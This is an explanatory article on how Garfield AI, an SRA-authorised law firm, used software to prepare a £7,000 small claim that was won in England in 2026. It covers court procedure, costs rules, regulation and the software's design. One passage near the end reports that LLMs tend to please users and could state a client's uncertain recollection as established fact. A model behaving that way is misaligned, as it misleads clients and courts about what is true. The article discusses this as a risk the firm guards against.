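# Garfield AI's 2026 trial win: how an AI law firm prepared and won a small claim in England

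## How a small claim works in England and who may run one

In May 2026 Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, won £7,000 in unpaid fees from a client, a hospitality business, at Wandsworth County Court in London. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, she used software from Garfield AI, a law firm, for all the legal work before the trial, from the first formal demand to four witness statements and the file of documents for the judge. A barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case at a three-hour hearing, which Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) dates to 14 May. The judge awarded the full sum and dismissed the client's counterclaim (a claim by the defendant against the claimant in the same case). The judgment is unpublished, according to the Law Gazette, so most of what the public knows about the case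 comes from the winning side.

### The court and the track

The County Court hears most civil disputes in England and Wales, from unpaid invoices to faulty building work. It assigns defended cases to one of four tracks by value and difficulty, and the small claims track is the simplest. *Part 27* of the Ministry of Justice's Civil Procedure Rules governs this track and makes it the normal route for claims of up to £10,000, with lower limits for some personal injury and housing repair claims.

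Many of the procedural rules for larger lawsuits do not apply to small claims, including the detailed rules on disclosing documents to the other side and most of the rules on evidence. No expert may testify without the court's permission. The procedure is meant to be simple enough for an ordinary person to manage alone, though there is still a fair amount of it.

### From the first letter to the judgment

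A debt claim begins outside court, with a letter before claim. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on conduct before proceedings, the creditor sets out the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts, the sum claimed and how it was calculated. In a straightforward case the debtor should reply within 14 days, stating whether they accept the claim, which facts they dispute and whether they intend to counterclaim. Litigation should be a last resort, and a judge can penalise a party who skipped these steps, for example by ordering them to pay costs or by adjusting the interest on the award. A separate protocol applies when a business claims a debt from an individual or a sole trader, as National Debtline explains.

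If the debtor does not pay after receiving the letter, the creditor sends the court a claim form, which identifies the parties and the claim, and particulars of claim, which set out the facts and the sum sought. Philip Young, a former commercial litigator who co-founded and runs Garfield, described the debtor's possible responses in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, a podcast from August 2025. The debtor may pay, which ends the matter. It may ignore the claim, and then the creditor can apply for a default judgment, which the court enters without a hearing because the defendant did not respond in time. It may admit the debt, usually while asking for more time, and the two sides then argue about the terms of payment. Or it may defend the claim, with or without a counterclaim.

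A case moves towards a hearing when the defendant files a defence. A counterclaim adds risk for the creditor, because she could end up owing money, and it gives her a second set of allegations to answer in writing.

Each side in a defended case completes a directions questionnaire, a form that gives the court practical information such as how many witnesses will attend and the dates they are unavailable. A mediator from the courts service then speaks to each side separately by telephone, in an appointment of up to an hour, to try to help them settle. This mediation has been compulsory for most money claims issued since 22 May 2024. HSF Kramer's *Compulsory mediation commences in County Court small claims* (2024), a law firm's briefing, called it the first time compulsory mediation had covered an entire part of the civil justice system.

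The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE* sets up the mediation scheme as a pilot running to 6 April 2027. The court normally refers a claim to mediation once all parties have filed their questionnaires. If the claim was made through the government's Online Civil Money Claims service, the court refers it after the claimant has seen the defence and confirmed that she wants to continue. Nobody has to settle, but if the case reaches a final hearing, the judge must consider whether to penalise a party who failed to attend the mediation. If the parties do settle, the court pauses the case, and the creditor can ask the court for judgment on any part of the agreed sum that the debtor does not pay.

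Delay was the government's main reason for the change. The Ministry of Justice's *CARM impact assessment*, which predates the scheme, put the average wait for a small claims hearing at 52.6 weeks. Mediation was then free and voluntary, and 52.5% of mediated cases settled, but only 19% of parties used the service. The success of compulsory mediation is harder to judge. *Compulsory small claims mediation update* (Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues, 2026) gives a law firm's impressions after almost two years. It reports that appointments are mostly six to eight weeks ahead, and that mediators have become readier to end a call early when the parties disagree about liability. About a quarter of the firm's vehicle hire and damage cases settle during the call, and in those cases nobody disputes liability. Taquidir's case depended on "the existence and terms of an oral agreement", Li told Legal Futures,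 and an hour-long telephone mediation is probably least likely to settle that kind of dispute.

If mediation fails, a judge gives directions (instructions for preparing the case), and the court sets a hearing date with at least 21 days' notice. Under the standard directions, each party must give the court and the other side copies of every document it relies on at least 14 days before the hearing, and bring the originals to the hearing. Parties often put these papers into a trial bundle, an indexed file that the judge and both sides use at the hearing.

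Signed witness statements are not automatic on this track. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A*, which supplements Part 27, lets the judge decide whether to order them, considering the sum in dispute, the nature of the disagreement, whether the parties have lawyers and the need to avoid undue formality, cost or delay. It also lists the papers a court usually needs in a contract dispute, starting with "any written contract". A claimant who made her agreement orally has no written contract to produce, so she has to prove the deal through what people remember and any invoices and messages that support their accounts. Witness statements therefore matter much more in a case like Taquidir's than in a claim on a signed contract.

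A district judge, the County Court's usual judge for smaller cases, normally takes the hearing, often in the judge's own room rather than a courtroom. Part 27 requires the hearing to be informal. The strict rules of evidence do not apply, and the judge need not take evidence on oath, may question witnesses first and may cut cross-examination short. If a claimant stays away without giving notice, the court may strike out the claim. If a defendant does so, the court may decide the case on the claimant's evidence alone. Young told the American Arbitration Association that a small claims trial is "not a very grand thing" and lasts an hour, though Taquidir's lasted three hours.

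The judge must give reasons, however briefly. The judge usually gives them aloud at the end of the hearing but may give them later, in a "reserved judgment". The court records hearings held on its premises, and a party can pay for a transcript.

### Who pays the lawyers

In most English civil litigation, the loser can expect to pay part of the winner's legal costs. On the small claims track, by contrast, a party who spends thousands on solicitors and barristers is unlikely to get the money back even after winning, according to *Small claims court costs*, a guide for claimants from Small Claims Court Genie.

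The reason is rule 27.14 in Part 27, under which the court may not order one party to pay the other's costs, fees and expenses, except for the items on a short list. The items that matter in a debt claim are listed below.

| What the winner may recover | How much |
|---|---|
| Fixed costs of issuing the claim | A set sum from a table in the rules |
| Court fees | What the winner paid |
| Travel and overnight stays for the hearing | Reasonable expenses |
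| Lost earnings or leave | Up to £95 a day for each party or witness |
| An expert's fees | Up to £750 for each expert |
| Further costs, if the other side behaved unreasonably | A sum that the judge assesses |

Apart from the small fixed sum for issuing the claim, nothing on the list covers a solicitor's ordinary work on the case or a barrister's fee for arguing it. The last row is an exception for bad conduct, and refusing a settlement offer is not enough by itself for it to apply. During the mediation pilot, the judge may also consider a party's failure to attend mediation.

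To see the effect on a £7,000 debt, suppose a solicitor charges £200 an hour and spends twenty hours on the letter, the particulars, the answer to a counterclaim, the witness statements and the bundle. These figures are invented but ordinary. The bill comes to £4,000, before VAT and any barrister's fee. A client who wins keeps about £3,000 of her £7,000. A client who loses is £4,000 worse off, plus the court fees. She would need a better than 57% chance of winning to break even on average, even assuming the debtor pays and ignoring the value of her own time. For a £2,000 debt, the same bill would be twice the award.

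Young said in the American Arbitration Association podcast that hiring a law firm is usually uneconomic for debts up to around £10,000. He sells an alternative, but the arithmetic supports his view.

The rule also protects people. Fosters Solicitors' *The Small Claims Track* says the restriction is meant to minimise the parties' financial risk, and a freelancer who sues a company and loses will not normally have to pay for the company's lawyers. Under the ordinary rule, she might recover most of her £4,000 if she won, but if she lost she could owe a large part of the other side's bill on top of her own. The protection is most valuable to people who do without a lawyer, because those who hire one on this track do so at their own expense, whatever the result. Computer Weekly reports that Taquidir's opponent instructed both a solicitor and a barrister. Even if it had won, it could not have made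 her pay for them unless the judge found that she had behaved unreasonably.

### Solicitors, barristers and the right to run a case

England has two main kinds of lawyer. A solicitor usually prepares and runs a case, which includes advising the client, writing letters, filing documents and dealing with the other side. A barrister usually argues the case in court, often hired by a solicitor for that one hearing. The division is looser than it used to be, but Taquidir's case followed it, with Garfield doing the solicitor's work.

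The law restricts both jobs. Section 12 of the *Legal Services Act 2007* names six "reserved legal activities", two of which are relevant to a debt claim. The first is the right of audience, which is the right to appear before a court, address it and question witnesses. The second is the conduct of litigation, which the Institute of Paralegals' *Guidelines & Ethics* describes as starting and defending court proceedings, along with ancillary tasks. Conducting litigation for a client requires authorisation from an approved legal regulator, as The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* (2025) sets out. Anyone who carries on a reserved activity without being entitled to do so commits an offence, as Russell-Cooke's *What's reserved* explains.

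Running a lawsuit for someone else is restricted, while much other legal work is open, because whoever runs it can lose the case by missing a deadline, holds the client's confidential papers, and gives the judge documents that the judge has to be able to trust. An authorised firm owes duties on all of this. Young mentions client confidentiality, conflicts of interest and the lawyer's duty to the court, and says that he answers personally to the regulator and the judges for how Garfield meets them. A client who uses an unregulated helper has no such person to hold to account.

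The restriction has two large, deliberate gaps. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* confirms that a party to a case is exempt and may conduct it herself, and that legal work outside the reserved list needs no authorisation. Taquidir could therefore have sued without a lawyer, as a "litigant in person", and got an explanation of the law from a friend or a website. She could also have spoken for herself at the hearing or brought a lay representative, since Practice Direction 27A allows a non-lawyer to present a small claim as long as the client attends.

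A business that issues and runs claims for its customers is in a different position, although lawyers still dispute exactly when helping with a claim becomes conducting it. Young says Garfield had to be regulated to do what it does. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorises and disciplines solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, approved Garfield.Law Ltd in 2025.

Many litigants in person now get help from AI chatbots. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that chatbots may be the only source of advice some of them get, and tells judges to remind these litigants that they are responsible for what they put before the court. The chatbots use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that have learned from enormous quantities of text to produce new text by predicting what comes next. Their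 output can vary and contain errors. A hallucination is false content, such as an invented court case, that an LLM presents as fact.

An expert system is an older kind of program that applies fixed rules written by specialists, so the same input always gives the same result. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?* describes these as "if-then" rules and says that traditional expert systems do not learn or adapt without human intervention. Garfield combines an expert system with LLMs. According to Young, the expert system controls the software and limits what the LLMs can do.

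## How the regulator came to authorise Garfield

### The founders

Philip Young qualified as a solicitor in 1999 and spent his career on commercial disputes, later at Cooke, Young & Keidan, a City of London firm he co-founded. The Law Gazette reports that he decided to retire from it in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. He told The Geek in Review (2025), a legal technology podcast, that he first tried the chatbot during a three-month road trip across America. When OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in spring 2023, he decided to build something with it.

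The idea came from the unpaid bills of Young's brother-in-law, Andy King, a self-employed plumber near Sheffield. Sometimes King's customers were insolvent or unhappy with the work, but often, Young said, they knew that a small tradesman has no time to chase them. King told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he usually wrote such debts off because going to court cost too much and took too long. Young had helped him recover some of them by hand. Young said a debt of £2,000 or £3,000 was worth a summer holiday to someone like King.

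Young then found Daniel Long, who was working on a PhD in quantum physics. Long describes the stages of a small debt claim as "closed problem spaces", meaning that the case can branch in many directions but each branch ends somewhere. The parties also usually argue about facts more than law. The two men spent about two years building and testing the software. At launch the firm had a core team of five and a wider team of 15, which included three consultant solicitors and a barrister, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*.

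### Eight months with the SRA

Young knew the rules for solicitors well because he had once practised in professional discipline. He concluded early on that his software would be conducting litigation and therefore needed authorisation. Before approaching the SRA, he took the idea to senior judges, and would have dropped it if they disliked it. They could not endorse a product, but they were in favour of the concept. Lord Justice Birss, the deputy head of civil justice, later described AI technology of this kind as "absolutely at the core of what we can do for access to justice".

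The SRA first had to decide whether it had the power to regulate Garfield. Young told The Geek in Review that neither Parliament nor the courts had clearly defined "conducting litigation", but that enough of Garfield's work was plainly regulated activity. The SRA agreed, and then had to decide whether to authorise the firm. Over eight months, in what Young described to the Law Gazette as "a grilling", the SRA asked about the founders' fitness to run a law firm, the product, the likely benefit to people who cannot afford lawyers, and whether software could work within a solicitor's existing duties to clients and the court.

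In *Episode 31*, an American Arbitration Association podcast from August 2025, Young gave several reasons why the SRA eventually agreed. The SRA has a public duty to promote access to justice. The SRA, the judges and the government were all worried about people taking legal problems to unregulated chatbots, and wanted a regulated alternative. The SRA also thought somebody would build such a firm sooner or later, and it liked Young's team. Young has an obvious interest in saying that the SRA liked his team, but the other reasons fit what the SRA said publicly. Paul Philip, then its chief executive, said it could not "afford to pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that might help people who struggle to get legal services.

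### The safeguards and the risks behind them

The SRA said in its announcement that it had examined how Garfield checks the quality of its work, keeps client information confidential, avoids conflicts of interest and manages hallucinations. For the first three, it "sought reassurance" that the firm had suitable processes. It gave no test results or error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review was technically.

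These are ordinary duties of a law firm, but software makes some of them harder. Garfield's clients upload invoices, contracts and letters, and the firm has to keep these private even while language models process them. A law firm also cannot act for both sides of a dispute. A partner at a small firm might notice that an existing client is suing a new one, but an online service open to thousands of businesses needs an automatic check.

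The most specific safeguard is that the software may not propose case law. A solicitor who cites an invented precedent in a court document misleads the judge and breaches a duty to the court, as well as letting down the client. This restriction limits Garfield fairly little, because most small debt claims depend on who ordered the work, whether the supplier did it and what the parties agreed to pay. It does not stop the language model from getting a date, a sum or a term of the agreement wrong.

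Clients catch some of those errors. Garfield takes no step without the client's approval, so someone who knows the facts can read each document before it goes to the debtor or the court. The client, who has to pay the court fee and may face a counterclaim, also decides whether to sue. But most clients are not lawyers. A freelancer who would notice a wrong invoice total is much less likely to notice that the particulars of claim omit something she has to prove, and she may approve a long document without reading it closely.

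A lawyer therefore has to check for legal errors, and the SRA said claims would get greater oversight in the launch phase. Early checks matter because a faulty rule in software can produce the same mistake in every similar claim. An error that a human solicitor might make once could affect hundreds of clients before anyone noticed. Young said at the launch that he was checking every document himself. He planned to check samples later, concentrating on defended claims, where the risk is highest.

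Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, because the SRA cannot discipline a computer program. In practice this is mostly Young, who told Legal IT Insider that he holds both compliance posts required by the SRA's rules, one for legal practice and one for finance and administration. If a defective document loses a £7,000 claim, the firm's insurer can compensate the client even though a start-up with five core staff may not be able to.

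The rules on accountable solicitors and insurance apply to every firm the SRA regulates. The restriction on case law, the client's approval of every step and the extra oversight at the beginning seem specific to Garfield. The Law Gazette called the case law restriction and client approval "conditions", but the SRA's announcement describes them as features of the system, and it is unclear whether they formally bind the firm. If they do not, Garfield may be freer to change its design later than the press coverage suggested.

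Young said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast that Garfield meets the SRA every quarter and tells it what the firm has learnt, as far as client confidentiality allows. Long said the software records which route each user takes through a claim, so Garfield can give the regulator reports that a conventional firm would struggle to produce. The SRA promised in its announcement to monitor the new model closely, but gave no timetable.

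### April, May or June 2025

Published accounts put the authorisation in three different months. Greg Lambert, who co-hosts The Geek in Review, dated it to April 2025 when he interviewed Young the following month. The SRA announced it on Tuesday 6 May, the date given in Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access* (2025). The Law Gazette refers to an earlier SRA statement "over the weekend", and the Financial Times had already covered the firm that same bank holiday weekend. The early publicity spoiled Young's plan for a quiet six-month rollout. Computer Weekly gives June in the summary beneath its headline but May in the article, so June is almost certainly a mistake.

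The SRA most likely authorised the firm in April and announced it a few weeks later, which would explain the April and May dates. In that case, the eight-month review began around August 2024.

### What "purely AI-based" meant

The SRA called Garfield "the first purely AI-based firm" it had authorised to provide regulated legal services. This was not literally true, because at the launch a solicitor was reading every document and an expert system controlled the language models. Law360 was less accurate still, describing the service as powered entirely by a large language model. The SRA's newsletter made an even more exaggerated claim, announcing "the first-ever firm using AI". The Law Gazette mocked the SRA for this, pointing out that many firms already used AI and that expert systems were fashionable in the 1980s.

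Young described Garfield better when he told Legal IT Insider that it is a regulated firm "not providing services through human lawyers". Its clients deal with the software, and a lawyer is responsible for the software's work, whereas at most firms that use AI, the client instructs a lawyer, who may then use software.

Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the '1st AI-Driven Law Firm' A Big Deal?* answered "Yes and no". The trade site considered the authorisation "an important step forward", but described Garfield as "a guided workflow with checkpoints and human oversight" and listed its predecessors. Farewill already sold wills through online forms, with a lawyer available where needed. DoNotPay, an American service, had tried to help people with small claims as early as 2018. Contend was using AI to give legal help and write letters, without SRA regulation. Macfarlanes, a commercial law firm,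 was selling clients subscriptions to AI document review. The site found one solicitor, Young, listed for Garfield on the SRA's register, and argued that the firm probably won approval because a lawyer took responsibility for the output.

This account describes the product fairly but understates the legal difference. Unlike an unregulated service, Garfield can issue the claim and handle the later stages as the client's law firm. Philip therefore had a reasonable case for calling the approval "a landmark moment for legal services" as far as regulation was concerned, though the technology was less new than his phrase implied.

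The Law Society, which represents solicitors, cautiously welcomed the authorisation. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called it "a significant milestone" in Gazette.ie's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025), but said the profession must make sure that the necessary safeguards are in place and that solicitors are accountable to their clients whatever technology they use. Corsino San Miguel, a legal academic writing for the Law Society of Scotland, saw a bigger change. In his view, the SRA had approved a system in which software acts first and humans oversee it, whereas a traditional firm would begin with a lawyer. He also asked how new lawyers will learn if software takes over the tasks they used to train on.

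### LawFairy, the second technology-only firm

On 24 February 2026, LawFairy (2026) announced that the SRA had authorised it too. Its founder, Raj Panasar, had been a partner at two large firms, Cleary Gottlieb and Hogan Lovells. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reports that he quit in 2021 to build the system, having learnt to code. LawFairy works on immigration. A user enters their details, and the system follows the immigration rules through a series of decisions to work out which visa or nationality routes are open to them. A reader can trace the reasoning afterwards. The eligibility report costs £149. Anyone who then wants legal advice goes to an outside solicitor.

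LawFairy is a purer expert system than Garfield. It uses generative AI for the interface but leaves the legal conclusions entirely to the rules. The Law Gazette observed that this appears to be a return to an older generation of AI, and Panasar prefers not to call LawFairy AI at all.

The two designs suit different work. Many immigration rules set thresholds that an applicant either meets or fails. A debt claim requires someone to read an invoice, explain how the debt arose and respond to the defendant's allegations, which is difficult to do with fixed rules alone. Panasar, who sells an alternative to systems that generate statistically likely answers, argues that such systems are "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work", where an outcome is either right or wrong. Many legal questions are less clear-cut. For example, nobody could have looked up whether Taquidir and her client had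 made the oral agreement she described.

The firms also reassured the SRA in different ways. Garfield constrained an unpredictable component with rules and human checks, while LawFairy kept that component out of the legal decision. Panasar told Legal Futures that his system needs no ongoing supervision because he and others, including immigration lawyers, had tested it thousands of times. He said the turning point with the SRA came when it understood that the rules were built into the system and that its decisions could be audited. The same argument persuaded his insurers.

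Sönke Lund, who chairs one of the AI working groups of the International Bar Association, a global lawyers' body, discussed both firms in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). He said that the lawyer as an irreplaceable human intermediary "is no longer a regulatory assumption". This fits LawFairy better than Garfield, since Young told Thomas that a lawyer still checked every document written with a language model. Lund also said that because the law contains exceptions and discretion, a rule-based system may fail to recognise that a case falls outside its encoded rules. He also wondered whether complaints procedures could cope with a dispute in which no individual lawyer had exercised judgement.

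Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Thomas that the system flags cases for human input when they require evaluation, such as judging whether an applicant is credible. That helps with cases the system identifies as difficult, but Lund is worried about the difficult cases it misses. Daniel Lundqvist, an officer of the association's technology law committee, thought the SRA had taken a limited step. In his reading, the SRA allows AI-led services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law" and does not endorse AI as a general replacement for lawyers. The SRA told Thomas that it had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm.

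When it opened to the public on 2 April, LawFairy described itself as one of only two technology-only firms with SRA authorisation. Reports after February 2026 that treat Garfield as the only such firm are therefore out of date. LawFairy made a slow start with consumers. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reported its first completed consumer case in November. According to the company, a Swiss man had learnt that his adviser had prepared his visa application under the wrong category. LawFairy identified the right one, and a solicitor found further problems before taking the application to approval.

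### Later firms and SRA policy up to December 2026

The SRA has since authorised at least one more firm that calls itself AI-native. Conclusive Legal opened on 24 November 2026, joining a "small but growing band" of AI-driven firms regulated by the SRA, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). It offers fixed prices for civil claims above the small claims track. AI writes the first drafts and a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm, so Conclusive is closer to a conventional practice than Garfield. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, said there was "no room" for hallucinations because the AI relies on a controlled set of legal sources. Her claim is too confident, since a model can misread a good source.

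A client can't tell from the label "AI law firm" who, if anyone, regulates the business. *The AI-native law firm* (Vajpei and Mishra, 2025) applies it to firms that build their service around AI from the start instead of adding it to a traditional practice. Businesses with very different legal positions fit that description. Kyra Law, which advises start-ups and employs several solicitors, had no regulator when *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) reported on it. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers regulates Alecto, a property firm with 85 staff (Rose, 2026, *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*).

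The government has praised both regulated and unregulated businesses. In a response to Parliament's human rights committee, published in late November 2026, it named four companies that use AI to improve access to justice. LawFairy was the only regulated company of the four, and Garfield was not among them, according to *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026).

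On 17 August 2026 the SRA published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), addressed to every firm and individual it regulates. According to the New Law Journal, the SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026 and was investigating cases involving inaccurate legal citations and poor supervision. Its concerns included hallucinations in court documents and lawyers putting confidential information into AI tools without proper safeguards, two of the risks it had examined at Garfield. It also repeated that individuals remain responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

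The SRA has also planned rules that could affect Garfield more directly. They would separate compliance posts from what the SRA calls "unilateral" roles within firms, but it paused them in autumn 2026, according to its *Latest news releases and statements*. When Garfield launched, Young was chief executive and held both compliance posts, so such rules might require the firm to appoint someone else to check on him.

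## How the software turns an invoice into court papers

Garfield's expert system contains the rules of the small claims process as ordinary program code. It controls LLMs that extract facts from documents and from what the client types. Long, the firm's chief technology officer, explained this division in *Daniel Long*, a late 2025 episode of Garfield's podcast, Litigating AI. He and Young put as much of the work as they can into the expert system because an LLM is unlikely to be right 100% of the time.

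The expert system therefore handles the deadlines, the client's options at each stage and the legal checks on whether a claim can go ahead. It also sends all letters to the debtor, filings to the court and copies to the client. Long said that getting all this to run smoothly takes most of the team's time.

Variation in an LLM's output is tolerable when the model is extracting a sum from a PDF and the client will check the result, but much less so when the software must determine whether a debt is too old to sue on. Young asked Long whether better models might one day take over the expert system's work. Long saw little point, because writing a rule once is more efficient than running a model every time the rule is needed.

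The division is less clear for drafting. Long credited the expert system with producing the documents, but Young told Thomas that LLMs create some of them. Both are probably right. A letter before claim follows a set form, so a program can fill in a template with the extracted facts. A witness statement needs original prose about events that no template covers, which leaves much more room for an LLM to introduce false details. Garfield does not seem to have published which documents its LLMs write. It has not named the model either, which Young described to the Law Gazette only as "enterprise grade".

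### From the invoice to the letter

Suppose a design studio did £7,000 of work for a restaurant company, and the invoice is 200 days overdue. The studio first goes through the identity and anti-money-laundering checks that law firms must make. It then uploads the invoice and any written contract.

The studio can also connect its accounting software to Garfield. According to Xero's *Garfield* (2026), the firm's own entry in the accounting company's app store, the connection supplies the amount, the due date, the outstanding balance and the debtor's contact details. These arrive as labelled data, so they should be more reliable than facts a model has to find on a scanned page, provided the studio's bookkeeping is right.

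The LLMs then process the documents. Long told the American Arbitration Association that many of them run in parallel, each working out how a different part of the claim should change based on what the client has supplied. The software shows the client the results and the reasons for them. In Long's example, the software had taken a company number on an invoice to be the client's own and recorded it as such. This is an easy mistake because an invoice may carry both companies' numbers, and swapping them would make the studio the defendant in its own claim. The client can correct the mistake by typing a reply in ordinary English.

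The software then checks the claim against fixed rules, several of which Young listed on The Geek in Review. The debt must not exceed £10,000, the contract must not contain an arbitration clause, which would commit the parties to settling disputes outside court, and the claim must fall within the limitation period, the time the law allows for bringing it. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young gave this period as six years for an ordinary contract and twelve for a deed, a more formal kind of document. The studio's claim passes easily. If a claim fails, the software declines to take it further, as it does with other kinds of dispute.

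The software's £10,000 rule is simpler than the law. Business Debtline, an advice service, describes a small claim as one that is under £10,000 and not complex, and a judge decides whether a claim is complex. A claim could therefore pass the software's test and still be assigned to a more expensive track, where the loser normally pays part of the winner's legal costs.

If the debtor is a company, the software also looks it up at Companies House, the official register. It checks whether the company is insolvent, retrieves its latest accounts and gives the client an assessment of whether it could pay. This may be the most useful step in the process, because a judgment against a company with no money is worth nothing. The check is rough, since filed accounts can be many months old, and it doesn't cover sole traders, who are not on the register.

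The studio now chooses between a polite reminder and a formal letter before claim. The software drafts the letter and displays it for approval. Once the client has paid and a lawyer has cleared the letter, the expert system sends it by email, post or both, or the client can download it and send it herself. She can use her own letterhead, Garfield's or a plain one. Garfield discourages the plain one because Young thinks it is less effective. According to Legal Futures, the letter makes clear to the debtor that Garfield is an AI service.

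### Interest on the late invoice

The letter has to state a sum, which can be more than the studio's £7,000 debt claim. Under the Late Payment of Commercial Debts (Interest) Act 1998, a business can charge interest when another business pays late. The Small Business Commissioner, a public office that helps small firms with late payers, gives the rate as 8% plus the Bank of England base rate. The creditor can also add a fixed sum for recovery costs. JustClaim's *Claim interest on overdue invoices*, a commercial guide, puts this at £40 to £100, with £70 for a £7,000 debt.

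The interest is £7,000 multiplied by the annual rate and by 200/365. The 8% alone comes to £306.85, and each percentage point of base rate adds £38.36. The base rate changes, so the table uses an assumed 4% to give a round total of 12%.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unpaid invoice | £7,000.00 |
| Interest at 12% for 200 days | £460.27 |
| Fixed compensation | £70.00 |
| Total | £7,530.27 |

The total grows by £2.30 a day until the restaurant pays.

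Any spreadsheet could do this sum. Getting the facts right is harder: whether the customer is a business, when payment fell due and whether the contract sets its own rate of interest. Suppose the invoice gives the due date as 03/04 and an LLM reads it the American way, as 4 March instead of 3 April. The studio would then claim an extra 30 days' interest, about £69, even though the program's arithmetic was correct.

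Taquidir also won £7,000, but the figures in her case were different. The Lawyer Portal (2026), a legal careers site, puts her original debt at around £5,000 and attributes the rest to interest. At 12% a year, £5,000 takes more than three years to earn £2,000 in interest, so either the debt was old or the site's account is imprecise.

### Filing the claim

If the letter does not lead to payment, the client can authorise court proceedings. The software drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, and the client checks, approves and pays for them. The software then sends them to the County Court over a data connection.

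Young told The Geek in Review that this connection runs to the court's bulk issuing centre in Northampton. The government's guidance page *Make multiple claims using the Civil National Business Centre* (2014) describes the centre's data service as designed for councils, banks, credit card companies and utilities that bring ten or more claims a day. Garfield probably uses that service, which would let a freelancer with one unpaid invoice file a claim through a system designed for large creditors.

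*CNBC Customer Interface Definition* (de Chastelain, Forde and colleagues, 2025), the technical manual for the service, describes what happens to a claim when it arrives. A gateway first checks the sender's security certificate and the format of the message. The system then confirms that the batch contains the expected number of requests and that no reference number repeats a recent one. Money Claim Online, the court's web service for debt claims, tests each claim against its own rules and stops at the first error, returning a code that identifies the problem. If the claim passes, Money Claim Online gives it a number, calculates the court fee and queues it for the court's case management system, which runs another check before supplying the dates of issue and service.

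All of these checks are automatic and concern only the form of the claim. They will stop a claim with an invalid entry in a field, but not one for work that the studio never did.

### What happens when the debtor responds

If the debtor replies before the case reaches court, the software analyses the reply, asks the client for any information it needs to assess the debtor's reasons, and drafts an answer, according to Legal Futures.

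Once the court has issued the claim, the next step depends on how the debtor responds. If the restaurant ignores the claim, the software helps the studio apply for a default judgment and sends the application to the court. This outcome suits the software best because nobody has to interpret anything. The program only has to check that the deadline has passed without a response.

An admission is a little harder to handle, because the studio has to decide whether to accept the restaurant's proposed terms of payment. The software helps with that exchange. De Chastelain and colleagues note that the court's data service does not let claimants' systems retrieve admission forms, so an admission has to reach the software some other way, presumably through the client.

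The data service does let them retrieve a defence or a counterclaim. In a defended case, the software helps the client answer the debtor's points, produce documents and attend the telephone mediation. According to San Miguel, writing for the Law Society of Scotland, it can also help with settlement negotiations. If the case does not settle, the software assembles the trial bundle as a PDF and writes a short skeleton argument, a written outline of the client's case for the judge. It also produces a note for people who have never been to court, whose advice includes wearing a suit, arriving on time and addressing the judge correctly. Taquidir's claim was defended, and the Law Gazette reports that she used the software to contest the counterclaim.

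Few claims get that far. Young told The Geek in Review that defendants contest about 2% to 5% of them.

### "Closed problem spaces"

Long's phrase "closed problem spaces" covers the fact that every path through a debt claim ends somewhere. It also covers the structure Young described on Litigating AI, a series of steps that each have fairly well-defined inputs and outputs.

Young brought a large flowchart of the small claims process to a coffee shop, where Long spent a long time trying to make sense of it. Long's first version of the code was one giant block of "if this, otherwise that" instructions, which soon became very hard to read. The team replaced it with a standard module for each stage of a claim. Each module lists the actions possible at that stage, so a programmer can add a stage without untangling the others.

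The same lists help to limit the LLMs. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the expert system controls "the universe of possible things" an LLM can do. If filing a claim is not on the list while the debtor still has time to answer the letter, an LLM should be unable to file one too early by mistake.

The phrase fits the default judgment stage well, because the inputs are few and well defined. It fits less well when a debtor files a defence. The list of possible next steps is still short, but the debtor can write anything. The restaurant might argue that the designs were late, that its manager had no authority to order them or that the studio agreed to a discount.

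### What the rules catch and what they miss

The Garfield software uses ordinary code to check whether a claim looks valid, because an LLM could give a plausible but false answer. To apply the financial limit, the code compares the sum claimed with £10,000. To apply the limitation period, it counts the years since payment fell due and compares the result with six or twelve. Neither check includes a step at which the program could make something up.

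The code can still be wrong if a programmer wrote the rule incorrectly or if the number it receives is wrong. For example, an LLM might read the due date on an ordinary invoice as March 2021 when it was March 2019. By December 2026 the debt would be more than six years old, but the code would calculate that it was under six and let the claim through. The client would pay the court fee, and the debtor's solicitor would then point out the real date. The opposite mistake would be harder to spot, because the software would turn away a good claim and the client might believe it.

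The main protection against a misread fact is the screen that shows the client what the software has extracted. It works well for dates, names and sums, which she can compare with the invoice. The ban on proposing case law removes the best-known kind of legal hallucination. Long also described a habit borrowed from software engineering, where competent programmers test, revise and retest an LLM's first attempt before putting it into a live product. His team therefore tries to break a claim into pieces that somebody can verify, such as an invoice total. A telephone conversation about a day rate can't be verified this way if nobody took notes.

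Long mentioned another problem with LLMs, which is that they are far more prone to pleasing people than the average human is. If a client in a debt claim says she is "pretty sure" the restaurant agreed to pay within 30 days, a model with this tendency could state the agreement as fact. She may approve the sentence because she believes it, and then have to defend it under questioning at the hearing.

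### Testing with simulated users

Long estimated that his team spent 30% to 40% of its time building the product and most of the rest testing it. Some tests were conventional checks that a known input produced the expected output. The team also had LLMs play clients who talked to the software about a small debt or something else. The team could then see whether the software classified the claim correctly and whether it got stuck during the conversation.

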